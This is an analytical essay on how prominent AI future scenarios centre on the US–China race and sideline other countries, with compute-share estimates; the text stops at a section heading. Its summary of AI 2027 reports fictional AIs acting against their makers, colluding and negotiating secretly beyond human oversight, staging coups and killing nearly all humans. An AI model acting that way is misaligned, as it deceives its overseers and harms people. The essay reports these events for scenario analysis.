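# The US–China race in AI future scenarios and the regions it leaves out

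## What an AI scenario is, and why its cast of countries matters

An AI scenario is a detailed account of how the future of artificial intelligence could unfold, and most of the widely read ones in English are about the United States and China. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) centres on two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, which race to build machines that outthink people. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) took *AI 2027* as an inspiration and centres on Caroline Dubois, a trade official at the European Commission in Brussels who can influence neither side. It opens with her in Washington while six people down the corridor decide what becomes of Europe, and she suspects that nothing she told them will matter.

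The two works have different protagonists, but in both, much the same small group of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing makes the decisions. A two-country story is an account in which only the United States and China make decisions that change the outcome, and every other state in it is a third country. *Europe 2031* is about Europe from the first line, but for most of its length it is a two-country story too.

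### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

Scenario writers have different purposes, and a reader who confuses them will judge the work by the wrong standard. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use scenarios to think about computing and society, sorts them into predictive, explorative and normative ones. Predictive scenarios describe what their writers expect to happen, explorative scenarios describe what could happen, and normative scenarios describe futures their writers want to bring about or prevent.

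*AI 2027* is a forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," its authors write, and they deny that they are recommending anything. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles) and on comments from more than 100 readers. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same point. The forecast should be judged by what happens, with some allowance for the dates, because the authors added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

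*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the British government's science office (GO-Science), was written for a different purpose, to help officials test policies. It sets out five exploratory futures that vary in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. They run from "AI Disappoints", in which progress slows and investors look elsewhere, to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. None of the five scores above the midpoint for global cooperation. An official can run a policy through all five and see where it fails, so it would be a mistake to fault the set because four of its futures do not happen.

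*Europe 2031* presents a recommendation as a story. It says that it is not meant as a prediction and that it aims to shake the continent into action. The decline it describes is its argument for five proposals at the end, among them very large investments in computing power and a coalition of states that each hold some part of the AI supply chain. A sceptic should ask whether neglect would really lead to ruin by the steps described, and whether the proposals would interrupt those steps.

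In practice, these purposes overlap. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built a set of exploratory scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* and afterwards turned to advice. It wants Europe to act as a trusted third party, supplying the technology for verifying what others do with AI, such as hardware tracking and tamper-evident logs. In a similar exercise by another think tank, CEPS, participants described two versions of Europe in 2045 and then worked back to the policies Europe would need (SUERF, 2026). This last step is usually called backcasting, which GO-Science describes as choosing the future a government wants and then working backwards to a plan.

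### What it takes to build a frontier model

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. As it advances, a country whose models don't improve falls behind. People disagree about how to define the term more precisely. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability, danger and the amount of computation used in training, as well as the view that "frontier AI" is simply hype. The definition affects which countries seem to be in the race. A computation threshold includes only developers who can pay for enormous training runs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no such threshold and counts models that lead in a specialised field, along with robots built on them, so more countries could qualify.

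Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. This definition is also loose, and the wording can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses a version based on economically valuable work. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, and the scenario's timetable puts superintelligence in December. If the interval is that short, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and much of the urgency in race stories comes from this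 assumption.

Developers need chips, electricity, capital and talent to build a frontier model. The chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts measure compute in chips, electrical power or arithmetical operations (FLOP). Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The later stages, in which developers refine the raw model, need less compute but far more labour.

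AI chips need a lot of power. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company draws 6 gigawatts at peak in 2026, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors, out of 38 gigawatts for AI worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Data centres and their equipment cost much more than any one model. Juijn and colleagues cite projections that the big American cloud companies would invest over $400 billion in data centres in 2025 alone.

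Each of these ingredients makes the others more valuable. Chips are useless without electricity, and even a full data centre produces mediocre models without good researchers. Each ingredient also attracts the others, which puts latecomers at a disadvantage. Juijn and colleagues describe a Franco-German plan for a European research institute that stalls in March 2026 for this reason. The institute needs a large budget to offer the computing power and salaries that would attract the best researchers, but nobody wants to commit that budget without those researchers.

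A country short of compute can follow the frontier quite closely through efficiency and distillation and still find it hard to lead. *Europe 2031* argues that efficiency adds to an advantage in compute rather than cancelling it, because a developer with more chips also finds clever shortcuts more easily. This is a good answer to the many Europeans who concluded that compute hardly mattered after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was close to the frontier and had supposedly cost a fraction as much as its American rivals. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes catching up much cheaper, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly push the frontier forward.

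Governments can also withhold ingredients from one another. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making machines or models abroad, and the United States uses them to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. They are most effective at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can block everyone else. Two of the tightest chokepoints are in third countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of the factories that use them to make leading-edge chips are in Taiwan and belong to TSMC.

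Open weights let a third country run a model without a foreign supplier's continuing permission, though the country still needs chips and electricity. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's service, and the developer or its government can cut them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds open weights especially valuable to people with few resources, but also riskier, because developers cannot recall them and users can strip out the safeguards more easily.

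### Three ways of being missing

A scenario can leave a country out in three ways, and *AI 2027* has examples of each. The country may never be mentioned, it may appear but never act, or it may act without changing anything.

Kokotajlo and colleagues name no state in the Gulf, Africa or Latin America in their main narrative, before the two endings split. Yet by their estimate, American companies hold 70% of the world's compute by August 2027 and China holds 10%, which leaves a fifth with owners who have no part in the story.

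Britain appears in the scenario but does nothing. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so the British government remains uninformed until Washington decides to share something. Taiwan is essential to the plot. Its factories make more than 80% of American AI chips, Chinese hawks press for action against it, and both powers move forces into the waters around it, yet no Taiwanese official ever makes a decision.

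Russia tries to steal OpenBrain's model but fails. When the public learns in October 2027 that the newest model may be working against its makers, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but no pause follows. The White House tightens its grip on OpenBrain soon afterwards, but the scenario attributes this to fear of the AI itself, the company's power and lost jobs, not to the summits. In *Europe 2031*, Europe also tries to act and fails. In 2029, with Washington rationing access to American models, EU governments vote on retaliation but fall short of the majority they need.

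These cases call for different objections. If a scenario omits a country, the author may simply never have looked at it, and a critic can respond by pointing to what the country has. If a scenario mentions a country but leaves it passive, the author has assumed that its government would not use what it has, and the critic needs evidence about that government's interests and past conduct. A scenario in which a country acts in vain gives a critic the most to examine, because the author has made a claim about power. The critic can ask whether Washington would really have ignored those summits and what the participants could have threatened.

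A scenario can also leave out a country's actions deliberately. GO-Science left all possible British government policies out of its five futures because officials were supposed to supply the policies themselves. Britain's inaction in those futures is therefore not a judgment on British influence.

### Who has decisions to make

The choice of countries matters because readers learn from a scenario which governments have decisions to make. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have made too little use of forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know what would lower that chance. A scenario can show how a decision leads to a result, but only for the governments it depicts making decisions.

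The Centre for Future Generations generated its futures from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations, and then discarded or merged most of them. Two of the questions are about the American–Chinese contest. One is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and the other is whether both governments have launched huge projects to outdo each other. None is about whether a developer in a third country reaches the frontier. The European Union is named once, as a party to a possible treaty. The think tank chose its questions for their bearing on policy, which is defensible, but they fix much of the cast before anyone writes the narrative. *Scenarios in Computing Research* quotes a 2006 remark by Selin that scenarios are "always selective and political".

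An American official who reads *AI 2027* finds choices to consider in almost every chapter, such as whether to nationalise OpenBrain, sabotage DeepCent or sound out Beijing about a treaty. The scenario offers hardly any to a British official, except perhaps whether to ask OpenBrain early on what it means by "deployment".

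## How the best-known scenarios treat countries other than the United States and China

Six widely read texts describe a race between the United States and China, all written since 2024 by people or companies based in the United States. Two are strategy papers, one is a forecast, two are sets of scenarios by AI companies, and the most recent is a plan. Other countries appear as suppliers, allies, hosts, customers or protesters. None of the six has an ending that depends on what a single third country decides.

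### Partners and bystanders in two strategy papers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected the US government to take charge of its development by 2027 or 2028, in a project like the Manhattan Project. Like *AI 2027*, the essay centers on a few San Francisco laboratories, a White House that is slow to recognize AI's importance, and a Chinese state that steals what it can't build in time.

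Aschenbrenner feared that American companies short of electricity would put their largest data centres in the Gulf monarchies, where a ruler could seize the hardware or copy the models. He wanted those data centres in the United States or in close democratic allies. His precedent for working with the allies was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' nuclear research. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, the London laboratory, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. He would offer a wider group of countries a share in the benefits of superintelligence if they gave up any project of their own. This offer would resemble Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with states that accepted limits on its use.

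Aschenbrenner describes what Washington would offer these countries, but he doesn't show them responding or acting on their own. Taiwan matters to him mostly because forecasts put both AGI and China's readiness to invade at about 2027.

*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to stop it, because the winner might be able to disarm them all. They could start by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Every state knows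 this and so has a reason not to rush.

This reasoning could apply to more than two countries, since any state that could wreck a data centre would have a kind of veto, even without a frontier model of its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless apply it chiefly to the United States and China. They discuss Taiwan mainly as a supplier that America might lose, which is why they want the United States to make more AI chips at home. They also want governments to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, which would impose duties on many countries. Here too, the strategy doesn't depend on a choice made by any third country.

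### What third countries do in *AI 2027*

Third countries do more in *AI 2027* than in either strategy paper, though much of it is in single sentences, footnotes and an appendix. They act fewer than ten times across the main narrative, both endings and the appendices. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Taiwan is the first of these countries to matter in the scenario, because of its chips. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, twice what it had a year earlier. This is equivalent to 3 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a yardstick), which implies about 25 million worldwide. Smuggled Taiwanese-made chips supply about 30% of the compute China added that year, Huawei's chips a little over half, and legal imports the rest. China's own chips are about three years behind the best ones designed in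 the US and made in Taiwan. The smuggled chips must pass through ports and warehouses somewhere, but the scenario mentions no transit country.

This shortage of chips makes Taiwan a target. Some Communist Party members raise the idea of a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026, when DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The hawks raise it again in August 2027, when OpenBrain alone has twice China's compute. In the more hopeful ending, China is preparing to invade by December 2027, but it does not invade in either ending.

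Russia is the most active third country in AI 2027. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. Russia's spies fail to steal it because, according to an appendix, they waited too long and hadn't infiltrated the right places. They do routinely steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no notable AGI project in which to use them.

Russia next appears in October 2027, in what may be the only appearance by a third country that affects the plot. When suspicions about the newest model, Agent-4, become public, Russian and Chinese propaganda bots help to inflame American opinion. A committee of officials and company leaders then decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to slow down in the hopeful ending, partly because of public pressure, and 6–4 to carry on in the other, where the public is just as angry. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't estimate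 how much of the anger the bots caused, and they say the public was already suspicious of AI.

In AI 2027, America's allies mostly wait for information. In May 2027 they are "out of the loop". The European Union knows as little as Britain, because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there. In August the White House gives useful information and limited access to Agent-3 to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), because it wants their goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict. By October OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-4, and the allies are furious that they have been seeing obsolete models. European leaders then hold summits on pausing AI development.

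#### The race ending

After the committee votes to carry on, these governments drop out of the story. In November 2027 the Chinese leader offers Washington unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and the president refuses. European, Indian and Israeli leaders called for a pause a month earlier, but they have no role in this exchange, even as mediators.

Both superpowers then use their AIs to rapidly build up their armies, while "the rest of the world watches the buildup in horror". In 2029 they agree to stop and to replace their rival AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its official purpose is to help America, China and everybody else flourish, but the two AIs have designed it to serve their own goals.

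Third countries make one more decision in this ending, which is whether to host the special economic zones where robots build more robots. By late 2029 the zones in America and China have filled up, and new ones open around the world. AI 2027 calls this "not a hard sell", because the early investors are now trillionaires. No government seems to refuse. Refusing might not have achieved much by this point, since Consensus-1 could already have overpowered humanity. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

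#### The slowdown ending

The other branch also begins with talks between the American and Chinese governments. In December 2027 their diplomats consider merging the two countries' research in a single international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat. They also consider a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three are organisations with many member states. The two governments don't trust each other enough and end up doing nothing.

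One short paragraph, set in February 2028, covers the rest of the world. Russia "voices open resentment" and hints at countermeasures that it never takes. Some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but Europe's capabilities remain insufficient. The Middle East, Africa and South America look on uneasily as they recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". The scenario does not name Africa or South America anywhere else.

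A month later the American committee that controls the leading AI debates whose interests the AI should serve, including whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but mostly puts the question off. In July the AIs settle much of it themselves. China's model secretly offers to betray its government, and the two systems divide up the resources of space, with the stronger American model taking the larger share. It expects to fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies", so the allies gain a great deal, though they don't know about the negotiation.

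Life then improves almost everywhere. A basic income and foreign aid end poverty in developing countries by 2029. In about 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the superintelligences have planned for years, and similar events follow in other countries. The world's states join a federal government called the United Nations but plainly controlled by the United States. Joining it is the last thing third countries do in either ending, and it is hard to tell how free they are to refuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending as their best guess at how people might stay in control of AI with a good deal of luck.

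### Customers and coalition partners in the companies' scenarios

The two AI companies are more interested in who buys what from whom than in secret negotiations between machines. *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which Sam Brannen wrote for OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, opens with the sentence "Only two countries in the world can build AI at scale." OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had used nearly the same words in an interview for Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*. He called the contest "a zero-sum game" and said that about $175 billion of infrastructure funding was waiting to be invested around the world and would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects.

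Brannen looks two years ahead and builds four futures from two uncertainties: how much compute each country has and how widely people adopt its AI, at home and abroad.

In "America's AI Century", the United States removes its infrastructure bottlenecks and leads in both models and adoption. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", China takes the lead in chips, models and adoption after technical breakthroughs at home, a relaxation of export controls and an American economic slowdown. Third countries feature more in the two mixed futures. In "The US Standard", the United States builds data centres more slowly than it hoped and China adds compute, but American companies still dominate abroad because of trust, innovation and alliances. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but China gains ground on cost and customisation, and a growing number of countries come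 to prefer it as a partner.

Foreign buyers therefore influence who leads in the mixed futures. Brannen lists market share by country and region among the three things to watch, along with adoption inside the two big economies and China's progress on compute. Third countries together matter more here than in *AI 2027*, but only as a market. Brannen names none of them, and their choice is between an American supplier and a Chinese one. He also expects the building of AI infrastructure to be concentrated in the two leading countries.

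Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published two scenarios of its own in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. The company has doubts about the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe a continuing contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. According to the paper, whether the democracies lead in 2028 depends mostly on what American policymakers do in 2026.

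In the future Anthropic hopes for, Washington closes the gaps in export controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. By 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and every frontier laboratory is in the United States. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the future Anthropic fears, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

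Third countries appear in several roles in this account, most favourably as part of the supply chain. Anthropic credits the democracies' lead to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and to the export controls that protect their work. It cites one analysis in which Huawei makes only 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another estimate, the United States would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Allied governments also belong to the coalition that writes the rules for AI in the good future. In that future, America's lead draws them closer, which enlarges the market for American AI and strengthens the lead.

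Anthropic's *2028* treats Southeast Asia as a loophole in American export controls. It cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models there, in data centres with American chips that the companies could not legally import into China. American law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. *2028* proposes tighter American control over remote access, without giving the governments that host the data centres a say.

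Anthropic treats the Global South as a market that either side can win. In its bad future, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across lower-cost countries, running older chips and second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. China can spare the chips because its own developers use American ones, which they buy under licence, smuggle or rent abroad. The Chinese leadership gains "significant influence over those markets" as a result. Anthropic wants Washington to promote exports of American AI now to prevent this.

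Anthropic comes closest to giving third countries a decision when it asks "policymakers in the US and allied democracies" to close off China's access to chips and models. Several of the measures would need allied help. The Dutch government, for instance, has authority over exports by ASML, whose machines China cannot replace. But in both futures the outcome depends on whether Washington acts, and no ally refuses to cooperate.

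### A deal between two governments, with room for others

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published a sequel that gives other countries a formal place. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation. It starts with a world on course for superintelligence in 2030 and describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay it until 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander describes the new scenario's unusual premise that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other government behaves as it plausibly would, including obstructing America when that serves its interests. Alexander wrote a little of the scenario but isn't one of its listed authors, and he says the opinions in the post are his alone.

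In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI advances persuades Washington that it has lost control of events. The president proposes joint regulation to China. Beijing agrees because it shares some of Washington's fears and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can.

To achieve this, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then trace the existing chips. Most of these are in large data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The paper estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The chips go to licensed sites that both sides can inspect, with monitoring equipment that engineers would need a year or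 two to develop. The paper also calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a decisive weapon with them.

This leaves time for careful progress. Private companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together, and these models are available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s the two governments hold the limit at about the level of the greatest human experts. They use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Around 2040, if all has gone well, aligned AIs take over the most dangerous government powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and begin to develop superintelligence.

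Accounts differ on what other countries do in the meantime. Alexander writes that America and China will at some point admit them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries agree to follow the rules, and in return they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. They also help monitor the special zones where AI-driven industry is allowed to grow. He considers none of this "strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario". In his scenario, the important chip designers and factories, including Taiwan's TSMC, are in America, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", so the two governments tell them whom to supply.

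The scenario itself gives other countries a larger role, at least in its wording. In one footnote, "the governments of the world" negotiate the limits on AI progress and robot production. In a passage that a critic quotes in *Is it Actually a Deal?*, countries everywhere end up banning training practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. How much influence this gives a country such as Brazil or Kenya depends on how clout is measured. If it is measured by compute, the United States and China would together hold a majority. In the same passage, President Xi agrees to one ban, after some shouting and threats, on condition that the United States does the same.

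Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, report a clearer rule for membership. The agreement would start with the United States and China but eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, with no global regulator. Under this rule, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would qualify because of what they make. Axios likewise reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

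Alexander and *AI 2040* agree that the US and Chinese governments design the deal first and other countries join later. No third country proposes the deal, changes its terms or threatens to stay out.

### The six texts compared

| Text | Who decides | What third countries do | How they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The US government and a few American laboratories, with China as the rival | Receive offers of partnership; Gulf states offer sites for data centres | Present but passive |
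| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States able to sabotage one another's projects, chiefly the United States and China | Taiwan supplies chips; others help to keep AI from terrorists | Present but passive |
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain, the White House and Beijing, and later the AIs | Spy, protest, host robot factories, join an American-led world government | All three ways, depending on the country |
| *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | The United States and China | Choose between American and Chinese suppliers | Never named; influential only as a market |
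| Anthropic's *2028* | American policymakers, with allied support | Supply chips, join a coalition, host data centres, buy AI | Present but passive |
| *AI 2040* | The American and Chinese governments | Join the deal later, help to monitor it and share the gains | Act, but with little effect on the outcome |

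## The case for writing about two countries

Writers have good reasons to give third countries minor roles. American companies build the most capable models, own most of the computing power and design most of the chips, and China is the only other country with developers close behind. A story also has room for a limited number of characters, and readers who want to know whether anyone could stop or steer AI need to hear about the governments that could.

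In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat counts a country as sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, operate, secure and deploy highly advanced systems itself. Using somebody else's tools or building applications on top of them doesn't count. Almost every government fails this test. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it.

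### Who has the compute

The most recent figures by country are October 2026 estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which use customs records to follow chips to their destinations. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%. China's share is 18% when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are weak.

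Many documents still give older figures, 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of the large computing clusters it identified. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank chart, repeats them and gives the European Union less than 5%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in this data are lower bounds, since they include only verified systems. The difference between 15% and 10% doesn't show that China's share has fallen, because the two methods count different things.

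Ownership gives a different picture from location, since an American company can own a data centre in Malaysia or Norway. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which could make a large difference. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

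| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by destination, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Known large clusters by location, early 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | up to 24%, including smaller American owners |

*Europe 2031* puts the American share at over 80% and Europe's at about 5%. The European figure is well supported. The scenario's appendix, *Compute Forecast*, starts from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025 and assumes some decline since, and the bank's figure for the EU is similar. The American figure looks too high if it measures where the chips are located. The appendix gives China 11%, measured by electrical power, so an American share above 80% would leave less than 4% for Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf, Canada and everyone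 else. The figure is more plausible as a measure of ownership, because the five companies' 71% excludes other big American owners such as SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre.

Chip design is at least as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output, already tiny beside Nvidia's, could shrink to around 1% of it by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China also has just three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

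On these figures alone, a story about one country would be easier to justify than a story about two. If 10% of the world's compute is enough to make China a protagonist, the 18% outside both countries should matter too. However, China's share is under one government, while the other 18% is spread among dozens of governments and much of it may belong to American companies. The main reason to include China is the quality of its models.

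### How close the followers are

Chinese developers have nearly caught up with US developers on some public tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap narrowed partly because GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%.

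These gaps in test scores don't translate directly into time. When the leading models approach the maximum score on a test, weaker models can narrow the gap even if their developers are no nearer to inventing what comes next. The best publicly released Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is larger than public tests show. The gap is also larger in business, where Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

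Both score comparisons cover only the two countries. For other countries, the nearest equivalent is a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that totals, by country, the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Germany, Japan and France used to be strong in scientific computing, but Epoch AI finds that they now have marginal roles in AI clusters, largely because big technology companies own most of the new machines and most of those companies are American.

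### Who could stop it

Scenario writers who give Washington the important decisions can point to November 2026, when new American rules gave cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences showing that no restricted customers were using their chips. Within ten days, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* story. Banks also withheld about $500 million in credit from a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

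Diplomacy provides another argument for writing about few countries. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses how governments might restrain a race that it treats as mainly American and Chinese. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, think traditional arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are often the same systems, so inspectors would have to look deep into each state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to make military AI recognisable. Cartels are easier to run with few members, which would make a scenario in which two governments strike a deal and invite the others later more believable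 than one that opens with a conference of 190 states. But a cartel of "leading states" could include more than two, and its companies would have to sell to many other countries.

### Eight worlds and one rival

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, is the clearest attempt to choose deliberately which countries to include in AI scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argued that most advice on AI depends on unstated guesses about the future. Jake Sullivan, who was the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman wanted American officials to state their guesses and test each policy against the alternatives.

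Their grid of eight worlds comes from three questions with two answers each. The first is whether AI progresses to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged", impressive in some areas, weak in others and held back by limits for a while. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, for example by stealing or distilling a model, or also need chips, expertise and infrastructure that take years to build. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on using and cheaply reproducing what others invent.

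| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A struggle to get there first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the top, with other countries uneasy |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread to many hands, so defences matter most |
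| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others could soon erase |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding contest in innovation |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead and time to work on safety |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread its systems abroad first |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Ordinary technological competition, mostly with open models |

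Export controls show how the grid works. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as officials could enforce them. In World 7, they expect less benefit because China could copy American advances anyway, and in extreme cases the controls might harm American efforts to win foreign customers. An official who favours strict controls is therefore betting on some of these worlds, perhaps without realising it. Sullivan and Feldman advise choosing the most likely world as a base case and then hedging against the dangerous ones.

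They gave China a question of its own because it is America's main competitor at the frontier, and they acknowledge that if other actors emerge, "the matrix would need to adjust". But each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. Asking whether Europe is racing would give 16, and adding India and the United Arab Emirates as well would give 64, more than any official would plan for. This is a good reason to be selective, and it applies even more to a novelistic scenario like *AI 2027*, where every branch that was kept had to be written out.

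The choice still depends on the reader. Sullivan and Feldman write for Washington, and China's behaviour probably changes Washington's plans more than any other country's. An Indian minister might care more about whether the United States will keep selling access to its models. Also, in the grid's four worlds where catching up is easy, it should be easier for South Korea or France as well as for China. Sullivan and Feldman partly acknowledge this when they say of World 4 that "another actor" might overtake the United States, but the grid doesn't include other actors.

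### When yesterday's frontier gets cheap

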